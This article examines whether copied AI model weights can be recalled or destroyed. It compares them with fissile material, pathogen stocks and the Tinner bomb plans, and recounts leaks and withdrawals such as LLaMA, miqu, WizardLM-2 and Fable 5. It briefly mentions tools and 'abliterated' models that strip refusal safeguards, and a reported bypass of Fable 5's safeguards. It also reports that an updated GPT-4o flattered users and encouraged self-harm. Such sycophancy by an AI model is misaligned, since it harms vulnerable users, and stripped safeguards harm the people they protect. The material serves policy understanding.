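# Can copied AI model weights be recalled or destroyed?

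## What is a file of model weights, and how many copies exist?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers adjusted during its training, which the developer stores as a computer file. Anyone who has that file, knows the model's architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use the numbers) and has suitable hardware can run the model. Like any other file, it can be copied exactly. A developer, court or government that wants to eliminate a model therefore has to recall or destroy every copy, including those that other people hold. How hard that is depends first on what the file contains, how large it is and where its copies come from.

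A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works on text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The software turns each token into a list of numbers, multiplies those numbers by the weights in one layer after another, and produces a probability for every possible next token. A single step with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs needs 100 million weights. The weights are random when training starts. The training software compares the model's predictions with real text, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the developer stops the run.

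Those numbers are the product of the whole training effort. In a study of how developers could protect weights from theft, the US research organization RAND (2024) identified only two other things a thief would need. One is computing power for inference, which means running the trained model; RAND put its cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the architecture, which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights or an engineer can memorize. Someone who has the file doesn't need the training data or the training cluster, which they would otherwise have to assemble again to reproduce the model.

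### The size of the file and the price of a copy

The size of the file follows from a simple product:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

"Parameters" here means individual weights. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with one trillion parameters fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second can transfer it in about 27 minutes. Engineers can round each weight to 4 bits, a form of compression called quantization, usually with some loss of accuracy. This reduces the model to 0.5 terabytes, ignoring a small overhead for scaling factors, and the transfer time to just under 7 minutes.

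Inside a data center, copying can be much faster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a training run on 504 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), reports that the whole cluster together read about 230 gigabytes a second from shared storage. At that rate, it would read 2 terabytes in under nine seconds.

Training a model costs far more than copying its weights. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It also cited an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years of computing. The developer pays for training once, and each further copy takes some storage and a few minutes of network time. A pocket-sized portable drive holds 2 terabytes.

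Running the copy requires expensive hardware. With GPUs that have 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size in data centers, the 16-bit version of the trillion-parameter model needs at least 25 GPUs just to hold the weights, and the 4-bit version needs seven. Most households can't afford that many, but a company, a university or anyone who can rent the machines could easily get access to them. Someone without enough GPUs can keep the file until they get them.

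RAND argued that the size of frontier models, the most capable of their time, gives defenders one advantage. The weights take up terabytes, and RAND expected them to grow, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or block than the theft of a short document. This is a reasonable argument about exfiltration, the unauthorized movement of weights out of the holder's systems, when it happens over a monitored network. Quantization weakens the argument by cutting the traffic to a quarter. The argument also doesn't apply to the copies a developer makes on purpose, which are ordinarily the great majority.

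### Where the copies come from

Copying starts long before training ends. At intervals during a run, the software saves a checkpoint, which contains the current weights and often the extra data needed to continue training from that point. Developers do this largely because hardware fails. *BitSnap* (2025), a paper on shrinking checkpoints, cites two machine crashes a day in the training of a model called OPT and eight a day for LLaMA 3.1. It describes saving every few hundred iterations as typical, an iteration being one round of adjustments to the weights. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) mentions other uses for checkpoints, including pausing a job to make way for a more urgent one, recovering from unstable training, and studying how a model changed over time. Studying those changes is a reason to keep old checkpoints after the run is over.

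A full checkpoint is much larger than the file needed to run the model. In one common training recipe, it stores each weight as a 2-byte number, along with a more precise 4-byte version and two 4-byte running averages that guide the next adjustment. That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for the trillion-parameter model, although 2 terabytes are enough to run it. A training run of 100,000 iterations that saved every 500 would produce 200 such checkpoints, totaling 2,800 terabytes. Teams therefore have a practical reason to save less often, compress their checkpoints or delete older ones.

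They do not always delete checkpoints quickly. In the 504-GPU run, each machine wrote about 20 gigabytes per checkpoint. Assuming the usual eight GPUs per machine, one save came to roughly 1.2 terabytes. The shared storage had a capacity of about 2,252 terabytes, enough for more than a thousand such saves. Over 55 days, storage use grew mainly because checkpoint files accumulated.

Even a single save passes through several places. In the experiments of *DataStates-LLM* (2026), each GPU held a 10 to 15 gigabyte piece of the checkpoint. The software moved the pieces into the host machine's ordinary memory, where it had reserved 80 gigabytes for them, and then to shared storage. Other widely used training software writes hundreds to thousands of files per checkpoint, according to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns*. The model can be run from the full set of those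 files, but not from one file alone.

Early checkpoints from a training run are poor models, but the last few may be nearly as good as the final version. The run in *From Detection to Recovery* had three phases, with training sequences of about 4,000 tokens, then 32,000, then 100,000. Each later phase started from the previous phase's weights, so a complete, usable model already existed at each changeover. Deleting the final model would achieve very little if the developer kept a checkpoint from a week earlier.

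After training, developers copy the weights to more machines. Evaluators load them to test the model's abilities and safety. Engineers train some copies further and quantize others, and each result is a derivative, a model made by altering a copy. Most of the best-known commercial systems are hosted models, which users reach through the developer's or a partner's servers without receiving the weights. Every group of processors that answers requests needs a complete set of weights in its memory, so the number of copies rises with traffic. A developer that serves users from several cloud regions normally stores a file in each, close to the machines that load it. Backup systems may duplicate any of these files.

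Many copies can exist without many people being able to take one. RAND pointed out that most work with weights does not require free access to read the whole file, and that developers can put the file behind interfaces that resist copying. But it noted that commercial models must be online almost all the time, which limits how far a developer can isolate them.

The figures below give a rough count of the copies that might exist of one imaginary model. They are assumptions and don't describe any actual developer.

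| Where the copy sits | Copies | Remains when the power goes off? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints kept from training | 40 | Yes |
| Stored files for serving: five regions, a 16-bit and a 4-bit version in each | 10 | Yes |
| Memory of the serving machines: 30 groups in each region | 150 | No |
| One backup of each stored file and checkpoint | 50 | Yes |
| A partner's installation | 1 | Yes |
| Total | 251 | 101 remain |

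Switching off the service would clear the serving machines' memory but leave 101 copies in storage. It is less certain that a developer could find and erase all of its own copies, including backups. The partner's copy poses a different problem because the developer does not control the machine it is stored on.

### A copy at Los Alamos

One such installation is publicly documented. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, announced on August 28 that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. In January, the laboratory had announced the agreement to install OpenAI's models on Venado, and OpenAI confirms that it has deployed reasoning models there.

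*What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a 2026 Vox article by Joshua Keating, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights. The laboratory's August announcement confirms the installation but does not describe the delivery, so Keating's reporting is the only source for the briefcases. The article also describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet.

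The security around the delivery resembled that for a dangerous object, but OpenAI kept its own copy of the weights and could go on serving o3 to its customers while a second holder ran the model in New Mexico. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, share the Venado installation, so one copy can serve several institutions.

The copies involved in other partnerships are harder to count. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes how Sandia set up its own instance of ChatGPT in its own space on Microsoft's Azure cloud. This keeps Sandia's questions separate from those of other customers, but Sandia may not have its own copy of the weights, since many customers' instances can use the same underlying model. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs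 Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*, the models were to run only on cloud networks and not in "edge" environments such as autonomous weapons. This restriction affects the number of copies, because a model that runs aboard a device needs its weights on that device, so every device in a fleet would need its own copy.

It is impossible to count the copies of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users can alter such models and run them on their own hardware, where the developer can see little of what they do. A search for "abliterated", a label for models from which someone has stripped the tendency to refuse requests, returns more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Some entries may be repackaged versions of others, and the figure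 excludes copies that their owners never uploaded. RAND concluded that once a model is public, guarding any particular copy serves no purpose.

### Withdrawal, recall, deletion and destruction

People speak loosely of "pulling" or "killing" a model, and the words can refer to very different results.

Withdrawal means a developer stops offering a model or its download. In June 2026, Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* reported that Anthropic had temporarily disabled a model after the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to its latest systems. A company can reverse such a shutdown only because it still has the weights. Withdrawing an open-weight model removes the download page, but every copy already downloaded still works.

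Recall means retrieving or disabling copies that others already hold. For example, if OpenAI wanted Los Alamos to return o3 or wipe it from its Venado supercomputer, it would need the laboratory's cooperation, because OpenAI cannot access a closed system from outside. Recall is harder after a leak, when the developer usually doesn't know whom to ask. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

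Deletion removes the copies that a team knows of and controls, as when a training team clears last month's checkpoints from shared storage. A thorough team acting in good faith can still miss a copy that a colleague moved to another disk for an experiment.

Model weights are destroyed when no usable copy exists anywhere. This often happens to weights that nobody has saved. When a training cluster crashes, the adjustments made since the last checkpoint are lost from the machines' memory. To destroy a model that its developer has saved, compressed, deployed and sent to partners, every complete copy would have to be lost, including late checkpoints and 4-bit versions. Any one of these is enough to put a working model back into use.

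## How do copied weights differ from fissile material and pathogen stocks?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil uranium and plutonium to weapons, partly by tracking how much of each a plant holds. Laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens lock them up and keep an inventory of the vials. One stolen copy of a model's weights is a working model, so there is a similar reason to control them, but these methods depend on physical properties that weights mostly lack.

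| | Fissile material | Pathogen stock | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more unit | Needs an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a plant to separate plutonium | Needs living cells or nutrients, and a skilled worker | Some storage and a few minutes of network time |
| Does taking it deprive the owner? | Yes | Not if the thief takes a few drops | No |
| Physical signature | Mass, heat, radiation, traces on equipment | Very little while the vial stays closed | None that marks the file out from other data |
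| Can an inspector count it? | Yes, within measurement error | The vials, but not what someone could grow from them | Known copies exactly, unknown copies not at all |
| Does seizing it end the danger? | Yes, for the amount seized | Only if nobody has grown or synthesized more | Only if no other copy exists |

Someone who obtains one copy of a model's weights can make a thousand more in an afternoon. Fissile material is much harder to produce, as Libya's attempt to build a bomb shows. The inspectors' final report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), describes uranium enrichment work that began in the early 1980s and ended in 2003. Libya ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Large shipments of parts arrived from December 2002, but they included no rotating parts. By its own account, Libya never produced any enriched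 uranium.

### Weighing what is missing

The IAEA plans inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. Its safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture, so they are not the smallest amounts that can explode.

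To find out whether any material has gone, the operator of a plant measures its stock at intervals and compares the result with the books:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30. The books now show 90 kilograms. If the staff measure only 89, the MUF is the 1-kilogram difference.

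That kilogram may or may not have been stolen. When the material consists of separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects MUF to be zero and investigates any other result, which may be due to a clerical mistake. At plants that process powders and liquids, the accounts rarely balance exactly, because some material stays in the equipment and every measurement has an error. Operators of these plants therefore calculate the uncertainty of the whole balance, σMUF. If σMUF is 0.5 kilograms and the errors follow a normal distribution, a plant that has lost nothing will still show a shortfall of 1 kilogram or more in about 2% of periods.

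A thief could try to keep each loss within that uncertainty by taking a little at a time. The IAEA calls this "protracted diversion", and one way to look for it is to add up MUF over several periods. Eight losses of 1 kilogram would total one significant quantity of plutonium. If the errors in the eight periods are independent, their combined uncertainty is 0.5 × √8, or about 1.4 kilograms, so measurement error would be very unlikely to explain an 8-kilogram shortfall.

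Nuclear material accounting works because a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place, so stealing it reduces the stock in the vault. When one plant ships material to another, the sender's stock falls by the amount the receiver's stock rises, and the IAEA compares the two figures.

An imaginary developer applies the equation to its 101 stored copies of a model. During a month, its staff save five new checkpoints and delete six old ones, and a search of its disks then finds 100 copies. The balance is 101 + 5 − 6 − 100 = 0. If an intruder copied one of those files during the month, or all of them, the search would still find 100 copies and the balance would still be zero.

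A developer can inventory its weights more exactly than a plutonium plant can inventory its plutonium. Software can compute a checksum for each file, a short number that almost certainly changes if any part of the file changes. This confirms that every listed copy is present and intact, without the measurement error that can hide a theft of plutonium. The inventory would show that a stolen disk was missing, but it would not detect copying, which leaves the original file unchanged. To detect copying, the developer would need an audit trail that records each time someone reads the file.

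Nuclear accounting has a similar gap, since it covers only the material a state declares. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, Iraq ran a large covert weapons program alongside research under IAEA safeguards, with parts of the program located near that research. The program was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. A year later, investigators learned that North Korea was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced. The IAEA responded by trying to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct.

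Inspectors can look for undeclared nuclear material because it leaves traces. They found particles of enriched uranium on equipment in Libya, although Libya said it had never enriched any. They analyzed centrifuge parts that Pakistan had handed over, took more samples, and concluded that the particles had arrived on imported equipment. A copied file leaves no such residue on the cables it passes through. Logs may record the transfer, but only on machines whose owners keep them, and someone who receives the weights on a portable drive will not appear in the developer's logs.

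Inspectors can also check that nuclear material has stopped being dangerous. The IAEA can end safeguards on material that has been used up, diluted until it is useless for nuclear purposes, or put practically beyond recovery. For example, an operator can blend highly enriched uranium with natural uranium and let inspectors measure the mixture. Deleting one copy of a model's weights, however, leaves any other copies intact.

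### Smallpox in a storage room

Pathogens are harder to control than plutonium but easier to control than weights. A laboratory can count its vials, but a thief could take a few drops from one without changing the count. Anyone with live virus, suitable cells and the necessary skill can grow more. Unlike files, pathogens can die if a freezer fails or someone handles them badly, and growing them can infect the person who does it.

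Smallpox is the best test of how well a deliberate effort to collect every stock can work. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or gave them up. The two remaining official repositories are the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the Russian research center Vector, near Novosibirsk.

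In July 2014, US government scientists clearing out a cold-storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found six vials labeled as variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The vials appeared to date from the 1950s. CDC tests showed that the virus in two of them could still grow, and the agency destroyed the vials the following year. Although the United States hosts one of the two repositories for smallpox stocks, the vials had escaped the worldwide consolidation, most likely because everyone had forgotten them.

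Even a complete search might not be enough today. In 2018, a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta reported synthesizing horsepox, a relative of smallpox not known to be a serious danger to people. The researchers worked from a published genetic sequence of about 212,000 letters and ordered the DNA in pieces from a commercial supplier. The smallpox sequence is also public, so destroying the last vials would remove the easiest sources of the virus but would not ensure that nobody could make it again.

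Making smallpox from its sequence takes rare skills and a well-equipped laboratory, WHO rules forbid it, and many DNA suppliers screen their orders. Weights are easier to misuse than a pathogen's sequence because the file is the finished product and runs as soon as someone loads it on suitable hardware. But a lost model is harder to recreate, because nobody can rebuild it from a sequence that would fit in a small text file and they would have to train it again.

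### Destroying the plans for a bomb

Weights have more in common with the drawings for a bomb than with its plutonium. A holder can copy weights or drawings without losing anything, and both are useless without something physical. At least two governments have tried to destroy nuclear drawings, and both seemed well placed to succeed.

South Africa built six nuclear devices and dismantled them around the time it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1991. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed the program to parliament and announced that the state had destroyed the design information. South Africa kept the highly enriched uranium, which IAEA inspectors could measure and compare with the enrichment plant's operating records. They had no equivalent test for the documents. Inspectors could interview officials and look for leftover papers, but they could not rule out that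 someone had kept photocopies. The weapon designers also still knew what they had learned from the work.

Much more is known about the Swiss case, because parliament investigated it. In 2004, Swiss authorities seized papers and computer files from the engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons, Urs and Marco. The three had belonged to the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear program. The former UN weapons inspector David Albright reported in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (2008) that the computer files totaled more than 1,000 megabytes and were encrypted and hard to decipher. The files included designs for smaller and more sophisticated weapons than the 1960s Chinese design that Khan had sold to Libya.

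On November 14, 2007, the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, ordered officials to destroy everything seized from the Tinners, including all copies. The Swiss president later said the aim was to keep the material away from terrorists. Peter Crail reported in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, published in *Arms Control Today*, that the order covered paper and digital files and that the IAEA oversaw the work. A project team led by the head of the Federal Office of Justice collected files from several federal offices until the end of December, and the files were destroyed in February 2008.

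Ten months later, on December 16, the prosecutor in charge of the case found another set in the archive of the federal prosecutor's office. The set contained a police report and 39 binders of attachments, some with plans for building nuclear weapons.

The parliamentary delegation that oversees the Swiss intelligence services traced how the set got there and published its findings in GPK/GPDel's *Jahresbericht 2009 der Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen und der Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation der eidgenössischen Räte* (2010), an annual oversight report. In spring 2006, before the justice minister learned that the files contained bomb plans, the police had finished their report and were copying it for their own use. They asked the prosecutor's office whether it wanted a set too. Administrative staff accepted because this saved them some copying, and did not tell the lead prosecutor. They put the binders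 in the archive for lack of space. The binders were physically secure, since the building had electronic access control and an alarm sounded if anyone left the archive door unlocked. But the team that had to destroy them didn't know they existed.

Other copies had reached two federal courts during appeals, and these were not destroyed either. GPK/GPDel concluded that a careful review of how the offices worked would have uncovered the set in the archive. The project's leader should have checked systematically where people had created, passed on, copied and stored the files. The mistake was therefore avoidable and doesn't prove that such a search must fail. But this search covered a single criminal case, the cabinet could give orders to every office concerned, and the order explicitly included copies, whereas an AI developer has far more staff and machines to check, and its software creates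 copies automatically.

The developer has one advantage over the Swiss officials because weights are large files. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight takes up about 500 times as much space as 1,000 megabytes of bomb designs. Nobody can memorize it, and printing it would be impractical. Software can search a company's disks for files of that size, although it will miss disks that are not connected.

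In June 2009, the Swiss justice ministry (DFJP) explained in *Affaire Tinner* (2009) that the IAEA could not take the documents in the rediscovered binders, so Switzerland could either give them to one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT or destroy them. The IAEA considered destruction safer. The ministry waited until the judgments against the Tinners were final and then, in March 2013, destroyed 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, along with papers on uranium enrichment. IAEA representatives watched, and kept a few of the enrichment documents at their own request. In *Après l'entrée en force des jugements Tinner* (2013), the ministry declared that none of the documents due for destruction remained in Switzerland, but it could not offer the same assurance about other countries.

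There were good reasons to think that copies existed abroad. After interviewing members of the network and examining their electronic files, the IAEA reported in September 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information was electronic, which made it easier to use and spread. Some of it concerned nuclear weapon design, which the agency found "more disturbing". Crail relayed reports that the advanced design had also turned up on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. A senior IAEA official, whom Albright did not name, doubted that only the Tinners had the designs and asked how authorities could recover them without knowing who had them. A developer that wanted to recall leaked weights would face the same problem.

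The inspection in Libya shows how checking material differs from checking documents, because the same inspectors had to do both. Libya declared that it had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate, and the inspectors tested the contents of the drums and confirmed the quantity. Libya also showed them two boxes of microfiche with designs for nuclear facilities. The boxes' numbers were not consecutive, which suggested that others were missing, and the designs lacked some of the most sensitive parts. Libya replied that it had received nothing else. The inspectors found no evidence against this, but they could not confirm it by measuring the boxes they had, and they resolved to keep looking in Libya and elsewhere.

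Destroying the evidence also had drawbacks. The Swiss delegation's earlier inquiry, GPDel's *Fall Tinner* (2009), judged the order to destroy all of it disproportionate. The cabinet first considered the specific risk from the bomb plans 16 months after the justice ministry learned of them, and there was no concrete threat at that point. Officials had not separated the dangerous papers from the rest in time, so the cabinet had everything destroyed, although it expected this to end the prosecution. The United States had suggested giving the plans to a nuclear-weapon state and letting Swiss prosecutors keep access to them, but the cabinet never discussed this. The prosecution continued, and the Tinners were convicted in 2012 after a plea bargain, but Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* concluded that many details of their involvement would never come to light.

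### Hardware can be counted

A strong counterargument is that weights can't be used without hardware. AI chips are physical objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can account for them much as they do for nuclear fuel assemblies. A smuggled chip is missing from the place it was taken from.

Edward Kembery sets out this argument in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), then questions how long it will hold. He quotes Sastry and colleagues' description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Large data centers are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell to particular buyers, and regulators can measure how much computing a customer has. The chip supply chain is also extremely concentrated, so governments have only a few companies to deal with.

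Libya is another example of how lacking a physical ingredient can keep a country from building a nuclear weapon. It received documents on designing and manufacturing one in late 2001 or early 2002. But Libya said it could not yet produce the fissile material, and the IAEA concluded that it could not make the weapon's components. The inspectors found no sign that work on a weapon had started.

However, AI chips are much easier to obtain than highly enriched uranium, because cloud companies rent them out by the hour for ordinary purposes. Controls on computing are also much better suited to training a model than to running a finished one. A 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model can fit on seven GPUs, or 0.07% of those in a 10,000-GPU data center.

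Those seven GPUs would not have to go missing, either. The IAEA distinguishes between diverting nuclear material and misusing a facility, for example by secretly producing plutonium in a reactor that is under safeguards. Running stolen weights on legally purchased chips would be a kind of misuse. The hardware inventory would balance because every chip would still be in its rack. To discover the stolen model, an inspector would need to know what the chips were computing, and a customer running a stolen model can look much like one running a legitimate model of similar size.

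The need for hardware limits how widely someone can use a stolen model. Seven GPUs can serve only a modest number of people at once, while a service for millions would need a large data center, which is much harder to hide. Cloud companies can cut off a customer they catch, and police can seize machines. These limits constrain a criminal group that wants to run thousands of copies at the same time. They matter less if the danger comes from a few uses, such as help with a single attack, and much less against a government that already owns plenty of chips.

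The constraint may also weaken with time. Kembery cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8.4 months, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 13 months. At the central rate, better algorithms alone would cut the requirement about 140-fold in five years. He also cites a projection that the total cost of training a model to a given capability falls about 1,000-fold over the same period, but warns that progress could hit unknown limits. These figures are for training new models and don't make a stolen file smaller. But its holder can compress it further or wait for suitable hardware to become cheaper.

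Someone holding copied weights can wait to use them with almost no expense or effort, because the file can sit on an unpowered drive. If police seize the machines running the model, the holder can load the same file onto others. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into finished bomb components takes 7 to 10 days, and that starting from low-enriched uranium takes 3 to 12 months. It uses these times to decide how quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion. Someone with the weights and a few rented GPUs could run the model the same day.

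## What happened when weights leaked or were withdrawn?

Meta and the French company Mistral each shared weights with selected outsiders, and someone leaked them. Microsoft twice published a model and then withdrew it. In every case, other people kept the model available.

### Meta's LLaMA (2023)

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. It gave researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry access to the weights case by case, under a license that allowed only noncommercial research. In early March, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

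The link led to a torrent, a method of file sharing in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. A torrent needs no central server, so nobody can stop it by shutting one down. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about 130 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary portable drive.

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and defended the policy of sharing models with researchers. Meta also sent a copyright complaint to the code-sharing site GitHub about a user who had published the model there. The user's page went offline. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, publicized the complaint and warned his site's users not to upload the weights.

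The complaint dealt with only one page, and the torrents stayed up. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the model was easily available through several of them. Someone asked Meta to add a torrent link to its GitHub page. Meta could choose which researchers to approve, but each one who downloaded the weights had a complete copy, and one copy was enough to start the leak.

### Mistral's "miqu" (2024)

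Around January 28, 2024, a Hugging Face user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it took prompts in the same format as Mistral's models and came close to GPT-4 on one test. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed the connection and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 to make the model so that the company could start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked version was quantized and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a leak.

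The upload, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, consisted of three files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. A 16-bit version of a model with 70 billion parameters would take up about 140 gigabytes, so the smallest file was less than a fifth as large.

Mensch edited the description on miqudev's page, under the heading "Might consider attribution", rather than demanding a takedown. Another user asked for the model's removal in a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*. People replied that they already had the files. One promised to upload them again if the page went down, and another planned to share them by torrent.

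More than a year later, Hugging Face still listed all three files. Mistral never asked for their removal, so nobody knows how much a takedown would have slowed the spread. A takedown could not have deleted the copies on users' own disks. Mensch described miqu as an old model that the company had distributed "quite openly", so Mistral probably had less to lose than a developer whose newest model leaked.

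### Microsoft's WizardLM-2 (2024)

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 as an open-weight model on April 15, 2024, and removed it a few hours later. They did so because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, which cited The Information. The developers confirmed the removal on X, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain*. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media.

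By then, several people had downloaded the model and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media judged that it "effectively can never be removed from the internet", and so far that has been right. One re-upload, *WizardLM-2-8x22B* by the user alpindale, had 9,808 downloads in one month in the summer of 2026, more than two years after Microsoft withdrew the original.

People can use the withdrawn model without downloading it or buying hardware. It has 141 billion parameters, so the 16-bit version takes up 282 gigabytes and needs at least four GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Featherless' *WizardLM-2-8x22B* (2024) is a commercial listing for the same re-upload, which runs on the company's own machines in a version compressed to 8 bits per weight.

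The license also made this withdrawal harder to enforce than Meta's. Alpindale's page lists the license as Apache 2.0, which allows anyone to copy and redistribute the files. If Microsoft released the model on those terms, the people who re-uploaded it had permission to do so. Meta, by contrast, could claim that the GitHub user had infringed its copyright.

### Microsoft's Mage-Flow (2026)

On July 22, 2026, Microsoft released Mage-Flow, an image generator with 4 billion parameters, under the similarly permissive MIT license (ComfyUI Wiki, *Mage-Flow*, 2026). Within weeks, Microsoft had removed it from Hugging Face for unclear reasons. Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, a short item on a little-known site, reports that the official pages returned errors but does not explain the removal.

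A user who had saved the model on about July 30 put it back online. In the description of *Mage-Flow*, M-vdBerg calls the files identical to the original download and offers to remove them if a rights holder asks. Removing them would eliminate only one of several copies. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow*, for example, offers 16-bit and 8-bit versions repackaged for a popular image-generation program.

After a withdrawal like this, users have to rely on strangers for the model. M-vdBerg published checksums, which can show that a file hasn't changed since M-vdBerg listed it, but left the space for the exact version of Microsoft's upload blank. Microsoft's researchers had intended Mage-Flow only for research under human supervision. M-vdBerg repeats that restriction but cannot enforce it, and offers no safety review or support.

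### From copies to derivatives

People also alter the copies they hold. Within days of the miqu leak, a user called 152334H converted the compressed model back to a 16-bit format. This made the model easier to train further and to combine with others, though it could not restore the precision lost in compression. *Senku 70B Full GGUF* is a further-trained version of that conversion, compressed again.

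Another derivative, *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, stacks three overlapping blocks of the leaked model's 80 layers (1 to 40, 21 to 60 and 41 to 80), for a total of 120 layers, 40 of them duplicates. It was still available in August 2026, and its page credits both Mistral and the leak.

Derivatives make recall harder because they no longer match the original file. A website could compare every upload with the checksums of the three leaked miqu files and block exact copies. This check would miss the 120-layer model, although all its layers come from the leak. Removing every model derived from miqu would require tracing each one's origin, and not every uploader states it as plainly.

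Nobody has a full count of derivatives. In May 2026, The Insider, a Russian news site, relayed a Financial Times report on software that strips the safeguards from open-weight models. The maker of one such tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded over 13 million times in total. These are the maker's own figures, and they don't show how many people used the models, because one person or automated system can download a model many times. The 8,000 or more search results that CBS News found on Hugging Face can include models made with other tools, so the two counts are not comparable.

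Even if the true figures are much lower, a developer would have an enormous number of copies to track down. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that open-weight models are often altered and redistributed many times, frequently in different countries. This makes it hard to establish who is responsible for any harm, and researchers often can't tell how far a model has spread or how people use it.

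### Stopping a hosted model

A developer can shut down a hosted model much more easily than it can recall leaked weights, because users of a hosted model never receive the weights. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

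The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded when he lost access to Fable 5, using a script that sent it the message "hi" about once a minute. The model replied just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time, and the next attempt, a minute later, produced an error. This was a little over four and a half hours after the directive reached Anthropic.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, about 18 days after the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the technique revealed little, because weaker models could find the same software flaws. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says this blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic could apply the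 classifier to every user's requests when the service returned, whereas users of an open-weight model can easily switch off any filter that is separate from the model itself, as Casper and colleagues note.

The suspension withdrew a service without recalling any files, and Anthropic could reverse it because it still had the weights. If an intruder had copied the weights before June 12, that copy would have kept working throughout the suspension.

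Developers also need stored weights to reverse a bad update. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which it could do only because it had not deleted its weights.

### What can a developer still do after a release?

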